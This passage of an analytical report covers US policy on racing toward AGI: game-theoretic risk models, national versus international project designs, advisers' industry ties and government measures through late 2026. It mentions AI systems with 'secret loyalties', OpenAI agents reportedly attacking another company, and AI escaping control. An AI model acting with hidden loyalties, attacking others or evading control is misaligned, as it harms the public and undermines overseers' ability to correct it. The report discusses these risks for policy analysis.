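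A national programme would affect both main causes of danger, the number of teams and the enmity between them. Merging the American companies would leave fewer teams, which is usually safer. But a contest between governments would probably involve more enmity than one between companies, and in the simplest version of the model only the product of enmity and the number of teams, $en$, matters. Four companies with an enmity of 0.5 have an $en$ of 2, and so do two governments with an enmity of 1. At $\mu = 1$ the chance of disaster is 50% in both cases, so the merger would not have reduced the risk.

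The model is more useful for showing which way the pressures push than for its percentages, which shouldn't be treated as forecasts. It assumes that the teams choose their precautions once, can't change their minds after a near miss, and can't sign an agreement. It also assumes that every bit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, which is often untrue, since customers and armies both want systems they can rely on.

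Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear the same pressures among states. Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", they warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than come second. Rendall and colleagues add that the most reckless racer may decide the outcome for everybody. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no chance of building AGI, but the survey results suggest that some developers would not choose to be careful.

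### An invented example

This example calculates how much extra danger a race could create before it stopped being worthwhile. The numbers are invented, and only show how the answer depends on them.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 20 and a catastrophe is worth −100. The country can race or pace itself, which means going more slowly and taking more care. If it avoids a catastrophe, it wins with a chance of 0.8 by racing and 0.5 by pacing. Pacing carries a catastrophe risk of 0.05. The value of pacing is therefore

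$$0.95 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20) - 0.05 \times 100 = 52$$

If $r$ is the catastrophe risk from racing, the value of racing is

$$(1 - r) \times (0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 20) - 100r = 84 - 184r$$

Racing is better only if $r$ is below about 0.17. A country in this position could accept more than three times the risk of catastrophe and still be right to race. But changing one assumption shifts this limit considerably.

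| Assumption | Value of pacing | Racing is better if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 52 | 0.17 |
| Racing makes the rival hurry, so racing wins with a chance of only 0.6 | 52 | 0.10 |
| A catastrophe is worth −1,000 | 7 | 0.07 |
| The rival races anyway, so pacing carries a risk of 0.15 | 36 | 0.26 |
| Losing is as bad as a catastrophe (−100) | −5 | 0.41 |

Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction could accept a 40% chance of catastrophe, but someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than any defeat should accept hardly any more risk from racing than from pacing. For views in between, a lot depends on how China reacts. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing to superintelligence, but they expect that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep talking and acting as though it already is. In that case, an American race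 would create some of the danger it was meant to guard against.

The rival's behaviour can also be a reason to race. If China's project might escape control, an American pause wouldn't protect Americans from it, and the risk of pacing would be higher than 0.05. This weakens arguments in which only the racing country can cause a catastrophe.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the country could spend some of it on safety. In the invented example, if racing straight to the finish carries a risk of 0.2, it is worth about 47, less than pacing. If the country instead raced until it was ahead and then spent part of its lead on safety, the risk might fall to 0.1 and its chance of winning to 0.7. That would be worth about 58, more than either pacing or racing straight to the finish.

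Katzke and Futerman answer this well, arguing that a rival will tolerate an American project only while the lead is small enough that the rival thinks it may still win. A lead large enough to leave time for safety work, they say, is also large enough to frighten the rival into attacking. Like the rest of their argument, though, this relies on certainty about superintelligence, and a rival that was unsure might tolerate a lead of several months.

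The winner also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down and make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for taking this for granted, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. There is some evidence that companies will slow down after a scare. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, though no law required it to. But two weeks is a small part of even a narrow lead, and the pause came only after the attack.

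Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has changed his views. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman quoted him as one of the advocates of racing they were answering. In September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the news agency ANI reported as calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same. Evaluators could tell the public whether a company was cutting corners, but neither company promised to slow down.

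Amodei leads Anthropic, which is near the front, so a slower pace could suit him commercially, but the company could also lose a great deal if others ignored him. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration has not consistently acted on that view. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

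### Guarding the models

A state project might also reduce the danger by preventing theft. A stolen model could go to people who would remove its safeguards, and the owner would immediately lose its lead, including any time set aside for safety. Government counterintelligence would help prevent theft, as Aschenbrenner argued, and this matters even to someone who fears losing control of AI more than losing to China.

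But tighter secrecy makes it harder for a rival to know what the project is doing. Under MAIM, the rival could then sabotage the project by mistake, or deterrence could fail altogether. Secrecy also keeps safety researchers in different countries from helping one another and makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A government can reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification by keeping models and methods secret while letting inspectors count chips and measure electricity.

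### Checking that a rival is holding back

Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement can work if inspectors learn enough to catch cheating but not so much that they expose a country's military secrets. They are responding to supporters of a race, who often say that restraint is naive because China could cheat. Their argument draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say arms control treaties are rare because it is difficult to do both. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that treaties are easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian version and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy.

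Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need huge data centres full of specialised chips, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet, since it doesn't exist. Governments could use satellites to look for the data centres, and get the remaining evidence from whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how they are being used.

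The claim that a superintelligence project would look different from commercial work is the weakest part of their plan. Companies already train their best products in the largest data centres, with the same chips that a superintelligence project would use. An inspector could see that a training run was enormous but could not tell what the resulting model would be able to do. A limit on the size of all training runs would be easier to check, but it would also restrict ordinary products, and companies would fight it. The limit would also eventually stop working. Katzke and Futerman warn that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to spot, and Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

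Inspections can check whether a country is keeping to an agreement without revealing how good its researchers are. This matters because Armstrong and colleagues found that racers who know each other's strength take more risks. Teams in their model can't agree to stop, however, so the finding may not apply to countries that have made such an agreement.

Cheating also matters less in a trust dilemma, because neither side wants to race if the other isn't racing. Katzke and Futerman conclude that little enforcement would be needed. That is too optimistic, because governments change and some leaders are far more confident than others that they could control AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took the opposite extreme in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. A government that followed his advice would run the risk of war that Katzke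 and Futerman want to avoid.

Some forms of cooperation need much less checking. In November 2024, three days before the Commission published its report, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, NSCAI had recommended that the United States seek that promise. Neither country can easily verify that the other is keeping it, but neither gives up much by keeping it. Rendall and colleagues worry more about weaker nuclear powers, which might automate a launch because they fear losing their weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union partly did this with its "dead hand" system.

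Rendall and colleagues are most hopeful about joint safety research, which they think could succeed even if treaties fail. If American and Chinese researchers shared methods for keeping AI under control, whoever built a superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to handle it. The two countries could do this while still competing. They would have to choose the research carefully, because a method that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful to an army.

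## Who would control a national AGI project?

How easily someone could turn a superintelligence against their own country depends partly on how many organisations have one and who can overrule them. The United States could leave AGI to several competing companies, merge their work into one national project, or build it jointly with allies. The Commission didn't choose between these options. It asked for a single "program" but wanted the money to go to "companies".

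A merger would also conflict with federal antitrust efforts. Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional, just after the Commission reported, that the government was pursuing antitrust investigations into Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia and trying to break up Google, which he called the world's largest owner of computing power.

### One project or several

Two weeks after the Commission's recommendation, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. They called it a rough note and thought it "very unclear" whether merging the projects would be good or bad, but they leaned against it.

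A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson thought the gain could be small, because the government could regulate competing companies and competition helps safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products. Supporters of a merger can reply that every additional developer adds another chance that a system escapes control, however well developers behave on average.

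The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead, leaving time for the caution Aschenbrenner wanted. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to delay the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A single project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would gain about a year, which a badly run merger could easily lose. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China might also refuse to pause it at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

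A single project would give spies fewer security systems to break into and would get the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a merger would make the trained model harder to steal but would give China more reason to try. A merger might therefore do more to keep the model from terrorists and weaker states than from China, the potential thief that advocates of a national project worry about most. Hadshar and Davidson saw no reason why the government couldn't protect several projects, but said they weren't security experts.

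Their main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems or lose customers, so outsiders can use nearly the same technology as the company does. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because they would all be dealing with the same president.

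Congress could try to prevent this with rules that, for example, let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project to lobby politicians and invest in the media. Unlike competition, such rules work only if the project follows them, and Hadshar and Davidson doubted that they would hold, because a project with enormous power might ignore them.

They listed several ways they could be wrong. One is that their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, below 10%, may be too low, since many researchers put it higher. Someone who thinks the risk is 50%, and that a merger would reduce it, could accept everything they wrote about power and still want the merger.

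If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the leading company could get far ahead of the others without any merger. Hadshar and Davidson proposed outside oversight of the leader and requiring it to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing power used for its best one. They also rejected the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make money.

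They advised improving whichever arrangement comes about, because they thought the difference between good and bad versions of each was larger than the difference between one project and several. A national project could do only the main training and safety tests, then pass models to private companies to adapt and sell. If several projects compete, they could be required to get a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable system.

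### How AI could make it easier to seize power

People who try to seize power unlawfully need soldiers to occupy buildings, technicians to cut communications and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators voted the decree down within hours, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out.

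Capable AI could do some of this work. It could monitor opponents, break into computer networks, draft orders and eventually fly drones, so the plotters would need fewer people. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing the plot. The chance that all of them go along with it is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\% \text{ with 100 helpers, and } 0.95^{10} \approx 60\% \text{ with 10}$$

The 5% figure is invented, and people influence one another, so refusals tend to come in groups. Even so, a plot that needs ten people is much safer for the plotters than one that needs a hundred.

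An AI system could also refuse if its developers had trained it to, which gives whoever trains it a great deal of power. Hadshar and Davidson worried about "secret loyalties", where a system seems to serve everybody but secretly serves one person or group. The people most likely to notice are AI experts at other companies, who would gain from exposing a competitor. In a merged project, most of those experts would work for the organisation they should be checking.

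All this is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and no AI can yet replace an army or a civil service. But a milder version of the conflict has already happened. The government stopped buying from Anthropic after the company refused in February 2026 to lift its limits on military uses of Claude. If a national project had owned Claude, only the government's own employees could have refused.

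### The case for an elected government

Supporters of a national project can see the same dispute as an argument for it, because a private company was telling an elected administration how it could defend the country. Voters can remove a president, Congress can withhold money and courts can overturn orders. The unelected heads of AI companies answer to boards, which are a weaker check. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

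A single project could also be easier to inspect, because it would have one list of people with access to the model and one set of computer logs. Congress could give inspectors a legal right to see both. METR had no such right when it studied Anthropic, and had to publish without much of its best evidence.

Secrecy would weaken these advantages, as it did when it kept Congress from supervising the Manhattan Project. Staff who reveal classified information can go to prison, which discourages the whistleblowers inspectors rely on. A president with a decisive AI system could also do lasting damage before the next election. A government could use its AI alongside its army, police and spies, whereas a company with AGI would still have to deal with a government that has all three.

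That last protection disappears if AGI is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expected, because a company that could disarm China could presumably disarm the US government too. This is a strong case against leaving the companies unsupervised. But an elected government can supervise companies through licences and inspections without merging them, which lets the companies and the government still check each other. A merger is justified only if it is better than that arrangement, and its supporters rarely compare the two.

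### Sharing a project with allies

British or Japanese ministers may care less about whether America has one AGI project or five than about whether any of them gives other countries a vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI improves itself fast enough. Allies who believe that have a strong reason to want a share of the project.

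CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is one popular model. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays according to its national income. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. An AGI project with the same rules would make its methods available to everyone, including careless users, so the model fits safety research much better. In February 2025 the European Commission used the comparison for a more modest plan to build large data centres that European companies and researchers could share.

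Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a different precedent, from commercial technology. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded the international organisation Intelsat in 1964 to run the first global network of communications satellites. The network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

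Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of countries with another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the Europeans held out for 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and contracts, the United States needed only another 8.5%, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate later, and from 1973 the new rules capped its share at 40%.

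The United States had the technology to build the satellite network alone, but chose to share it to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Imposing a network on them would have defeated that purpose. The United States also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. AGI needs no ground stations, and a country seeking a military advantage would have good reason not to share it. The better argument for the comparison is that America depends on its allies for chips and chip-making machines more than it ever depended on them for satellites.

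Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal on the precedent. The project would have nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| | CERN | Intelsat under its 1964 rules | Forethought's proposal for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Member states, one vote each | Members, by expected use; US 60.1% | Countries, by shares held; US 52% |
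| Who pays | Members, by national income | Members, who invest and pay for use | Founders, other members and private investors |
| Who gets access | Everybody, through published results | Members get satellite service and technical data | Countries that obey the training limit can pay for restricted use |

The other eight founders would have 15% of the shares between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies. The proposal assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid for it in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe about $520 billion, nearly four years of spending on the Manhattan Project's scale. The other eight would together owe about $150 billion.

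Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, countries would stop training models with more than $10^{27}$ operations outside the project, unless the project approves. That limit is ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order on AI. Countries that complied would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude the others from all AI-related trade.

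The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the system or when to release it, would require two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the Americans would need five of the other eight. But the draft treaty omits the founders' rule, and companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American share of the votes would be

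$$\frac{52}{77} \approx 67.5\%$$

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone. Changing a few words of the treaty would fix this, but the allies would need to notice the problem before signing.

The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder's leaders would have a switch to shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the trained model and divide it so that unlocking it required two-thirds of the founders. This would help against theft, but the project would have to unlock the model to use it, and a government could then seize a working copy from a data centre on its soil. If each founder held an equal part, six allies could also unlock the model without American consent. Forethought's author conceded that Washington might not accept the switches.

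Other countries have reasons to refuse too. The allies would pay for a project that America could mostly direct. China could join and buy shares, but would have to give up independent work on the largest models for a minority stake. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, although Taiwan makes most of the processors the project would need. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also doubted that a project with so many members could keep the technology from spreading.

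Forethought's author thought allies could persuade the United States by offering money, talent and secure supplies of chips, or by threatening to withhold chip-making machines or build a rival system. He accepted that such threats look very unlikely today, but thought they might not have to be very credible, because the project requires so little of the United States. However, such a project also gives allies little protection from the United States. He has become more hesitant about the proposal since writing it, partly because he now thinks that self-improving AI may take off less dramatically and that ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to make AI systems do what people want.

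### Who gives the advice

A national project would give some companies very large contracts, so it matters whether the people recommending one have ties to those companies. Jacob Helberg, who made the public case for the Commission's proposal, was at the time senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and businesses. Both roles were public knowledge. Martina and Tong mentioned them when they quoted him on the day of the report, and *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China* (Daniel, 2023) had mentioned them earlier.

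Helberg sat on the Commission from 2022 to 2024 and was an early investor in several fast-growing technology companies, according to the Milken Institute's biography *Jacob Helberg*. In spring 2024 he was organising a conference and private dinner in Washington for more than 100 technology executives and investors, including Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. NYU's alumni notice *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024) says the event was meant to encourage "more hawkishness toward China's progress in A.I."

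More of Helberg's interests became public when he joined the State Department. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reported that he planned to keep investments in dozens of AI, defence and financial technology companies, including OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril. Shaw's *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* (2025) reported that he acknowledged a heightened risk of conflicts of interest. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate for the money the Commission wanted Congress to spend. But Helberg filed his disclosure six months after the Commission reported, so it doesn't establish what he owned when he voted.

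NSCAI had closer ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt was still on the board of Google's parent company when he became NSCAI's chairman. The other commissioners included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. Their report recommended that the government provide researchers with cloud computing, which all four companies sell.

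The rules for the two bodies differed. Congress set up NSCAI within the executive branch, where it is a crime for officials to take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances unless they have a waiver or exemption. Advice on broad national policy usually doesn't count as a specific matter. Part-time advisers in the executive branch generally report their investments confidentially to ethics officials, so the public can't check them. However, a federal judge ruled that NSCAI had to answer freedom-of-information requests and hold open meetings.

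The US-China Commission belongs to the legislative branch, which that criminal law doesn't cover. Highly paid legislative officials file public financial reports, but generally only if they work more than 60 days a year, so whether a part-time commissioner must file may depend on how many days they work. The law on federal advisory committees, which also applies to the Commission, requires balanced membership and mostly open meetings, but not that members publish their investments.

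None of this shows that anyone's finances shaped the AGI recommendation. Ball and Lovely produced no direct evidence of that, such as a draft with a company's changes in it or a colleague's account of who pushed for the text and why. Helberg was one of 12 commissioners, and he had published a book about technological conflict with China in 2021, before he advised Palantir, so perhaps he took the Palantir job because of his views. Industry ties also don't easily explain the proposal, because NSCAI had more technology executives than the Commission and never asked for a race to AGI.

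Defenders of such appointments usually argue that most people who understand advanced AI work in the industry or invest in it. This argument has considerable merit. The errors about AI in the Commission's technology chapter suggest that it needed more technical expertise. The government has the same difficulty finding experts without ties to the industry. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that the four leaders of the administration's new AI task force include a former managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a former Uber executive. David Sacks, who until recently advised the White House on AI, is a venture capitalist, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

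But an advisory body can draw on the expertise of people from the industry by calling them as witnesses, without giving them a vote. If it does want them as members, it could print their current jobs and investments beside each recommendation that might affect those interests. A senator reading the Commission's proposal could then see which of the 12 commissioners stood to gain from it.

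## What has the US government done with the advice?

By early December 2026, two years after the Commission reported, the US government had adopted the language of the AGI recommendation far more than its substance. Officials often talk about a race and have compared AI with the Manhattan Project. But none of their main measures commits the government to acquiring AGI, and the funding is a tiny fraction of what the Manhattan Project would cost today.

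The Commission would probably have welcomed much of what the government did, but that alone doesn't show that the government followed its advice. A fair test is whether a measure does what the Commission asked, for the purpose the Commission gave. Faster permits for data centres would help an AGI programme, but they would also help a company sell more advertising, and the administration wanted them anyway. Even if a measure passed the test, the idea for it could have come from Aschenbrenner's essay or from the companies.

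### A race without a finishing line

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made "global AI dominance" a national policy and gave his aides 180 days to write a plan for it. They published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They compared competition over AI to the space race, a comparison that NSCAI's commissioners had rejected four years earlier.

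The plan contains more than 90 proposed actions, most of which would help private companies. Agencies would remove regulations, speed up permits, train electricians to wire data centres, and help American companies sell complete packages of chips and models to allies. The plan also addresses safety more than the Commission did. Officials would test advanced models for dangers, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and fund research on understanding and controlling AI.

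America's AI Action Plan does not set a goal of acquiring AGI or explain how the country would know it had won the race. It encourages American developers to publish open-weight models so that businesses and researchers everywhere will build on American technology. This is a sensible way to win customers, but it doesn't suggest that anyone expected the next model to decide the race, and the same is true of the Chinese companies' open models.

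Kratsios defended the plan before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, at a hearing transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the full committee, promoted a bill there that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. He wanted the government to regulate the companies less, whereas the Commission wanted it to pay them and give their orders priority.

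Chris Wright, the energy secretary, came closer to the Commission's language, repeatedly describing the AI race in 2025 as a second Manhattan Project. His department inherited the laboratories of the first one, and in November Trump gave it an AI programme that fit the comparison.

### The Genesis Mission

The order Trump signed on 24 November 2025 set up the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. It required the Energy Department to build a single computing platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, some of which has never been public. Researchers would use the data to train models for particular sciences. AI agents would then propose hypotheses and help test them, sometimes in laboratories where robots do the experiments, and the results would go back into the models.

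The department had to choose at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical minerals. It announced 26 problems in February 2026. Its overall aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project in some ways. It uses the same laboratories, has the president's backing and involves the leading companies. By December 2025, 24 organisations had signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. But its goals are different, and it could meet all of them without producing AGI, which by the Commission's definition has to be good at everything. For example, a model that predicts how the hot gas in a fusion reactor will behave can be excellent at that and useless for anything else. A company could also build AGI without any help from Genesis.

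The two goals overlap a little in a July 2025 law, in which Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million for scientific AI. Part of the money was for early work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The phrase could refer to the kind of AI that some people worry would cause an intelligence explosion, but it could also describe a model that improves with new experimental data. The $150 million would not pay for much of a modern training run.

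Trump's Genesis order provided no money, because only Congress can appropriate it. The Energy Department announced over $320 million of investments in December 2025 and offered research teams a further $293 million in March 2026, a little over $600 million in total. A programme with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would cost about $132 billion a year. Even if the department spent all of the $600 million in one year, that would be about half of one per cent of that cost.

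The order also gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show an early version of the platform working on at least one problem. A successful demonstration would show that the computers, data and models could work together, but not that research had become faster. The ten-year goal is more important but much harder to check, since economists don't agree on how to measure the productivity of research.

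The Genesis Mission is much closer to what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended in 2021 than to the advice of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. NSCAI asked for shared computing power, test sites and data for researchers, and the Energy Department is now building something similar.

### Money for companies, contracts and ratings

The Commission wanted Congress to fund the leading AI companies directly. The nearest equivalent came in the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to use their existing models to develop AI agents for military and office work. The maximum total of $800 million is about what the four largest technology investors spend in ten hours, so it would not have changed any company's plans for AGI.

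The request for "broad multiyear contracting authority" has mattered less than the Commission expected, because the Pentagon could sign these contracts without it. OpenAI's was an "other transaction", a type of agreement the Pentagon already used for prototypes. In April 2025 Trump had told the department to prefer commercial products and to use such agreements more often. They work well for a $200 million trial, but a company that had to borrow tens of billions to build a data centre for the government would still want a multiyear contract. The AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, do not grant the broader authority.

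The AI Action Plan recommends something somewhat like a DX rating, in which the Pentagon would negotiate agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. If war broke out over Taiwan, for example, the armed forces could move ahead of commercial customers. But the companies would have to agree to the terms in advance, and the priority would begin only with the emergency, whereas a DX rating is compulsory, applies in peacetime and covers the whole supply chain.

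Neither the Action Plan nor the Genesis order gives AI a DX rating. The secretary of defense could have approved one without announcing it, but the AI provisions of the 2026 act don't contain the order to the secretary that the Commission wanted.

| What the Commission asked for | Closest measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A national goal of acquiring AGI | "Global AI dominance" and the AI Action Plan | No AGI target |
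| Funding for leading AI companies | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each; Genesis | Pays for uses of AI and for science |
| Broad multiyear contracting authority | Wider use of "other transactions" | Existing powers, no long-term commitment |
| DX rating for the AI "ecosystem" | Proposed agreements on emergency access to computing | Negotiated, and only for emergencies |

All four measures resemble the advice but do not follow it. Most come from the executive branch, so a later president could drop them. Leland Miller, one of the commissioners, made the general point to ChinaTalk that administrations are "fleeting" and lasting policy needs Congress.

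### The Pentagon's strategy and its AGI committee

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". He chose seven projects, each with one leader and a fast schedule. They include developing tactics for swarms of drones, using AI agents to plan and manage battles, and putting commercial AI models on the computers of about three million military and civilian staff. He also set up a board that could waive the department's own rules when they got in the way.

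Hegseth wanted the armed forces to be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This is almost the reverse of a Manhattan Project, because the Pentagon would let companies decide what to build, wait until everyone could buy it, and try to put it to use faster than other armies. The plan is reasonable if Mitre is right that using a technology at scale usually matters more than inventing it.

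The approach is also risky. Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Racers in Armstrong and colleagues' model face much the same choice between speed and safety, and Hegseth chose speed. He also told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon lost one of the four suppliers it had chosen the previous summer because Anthropic refused to accept such terms in February.

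The strategy covers existing AI. Congress assigned AGI to a separate body in section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, which required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-in-command of each military service and the department's senior technology officials.

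The committee's duties are mostly to forecast and prepare. Its members must:

- study the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as more capable frontier models and AI agents
- assess what China and other rivals are doing, and how their progress compares with America's
- work out how AGI could affect military operations, and how the department could adopt it
- write policies for managing the risks, including how people would keep the ability to override or shut down a system.

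The law requires the committee to meet at least once a quarter, report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of that year. It doesn't require the members to publish minutes, so the report will probably be the first good evidence of how seriously they took the work. In four meetings, these very busy officials could produce a useful plan, or they could leave their staff to write the report quickly.

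The committee is the most direct response to AGI that Congress has written into defence law, and it follows the Senate working group's advice much more closely than the Commission's. The senators wanted experts to study AGI before anyone chose a policy, and the committee will do roughly that for the armed forces. Congress has not funded it to build anything or instructed it to win a race to AGI.

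The committee could still lead to what the Commission wanted. One of its leaders, the deputy secretary, can approve DX ratings and could do so immediately if the committee concludes that AGI is close and the Pentagon needs its own supply of chips.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Hours later he signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old term in any applicable setting (text printed in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

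The order did not change what the government is trying to build. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The usual legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people have set. The term therefore includes software that predicts which parcels will arrive late, which is far less than a Manhattan Project would aim to build.

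The new name makes it much harder to tell what officials are promising. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something like the higher of the Commission's two standards. An official who now promises that America will lead in Super Intelligence may mean that, or may mean something as ordinary as a better chatbot for the tax office. Under the order, the ordinary meaning is the safer assumption.

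A new definition could change this. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for Congress to write into law, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also had to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition that required superhuman ability, the government would finally have an official description of something like AGI. If Congress copied the old definition under the new name, it would write the confusion into law.

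The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the name by citing the technology's growing abilities. Trump's own explanation was that "artificial" makes it sound fake. Hindustan Times suggested another motive, improving public opinion of AI, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Such opposition would be a problem for any crash programme, since its largest data centres would have to be built in existing communities.

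### The accord and the task force

At the same White House meeting, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. According to Reuters, as relayed by Moise (2026) in *Trump schimbă oficial denumirea AI în „Super Intelligence”*, the companies agreed to have strong internal controls, teams that monitor their systems, outside audits, and board supervision.

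Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that fired its auditor might be embarrassed but would break no law. The accord also gives the companies no money and sets them no target. Of the earlier advice, it is perhaps closest to the safeguards that Harris and colleagues proposed to the State Department in 2024, but they wanted those safeguards to be compulsory, with a licence at stake.

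Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, in a social media post. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, names four of its members:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
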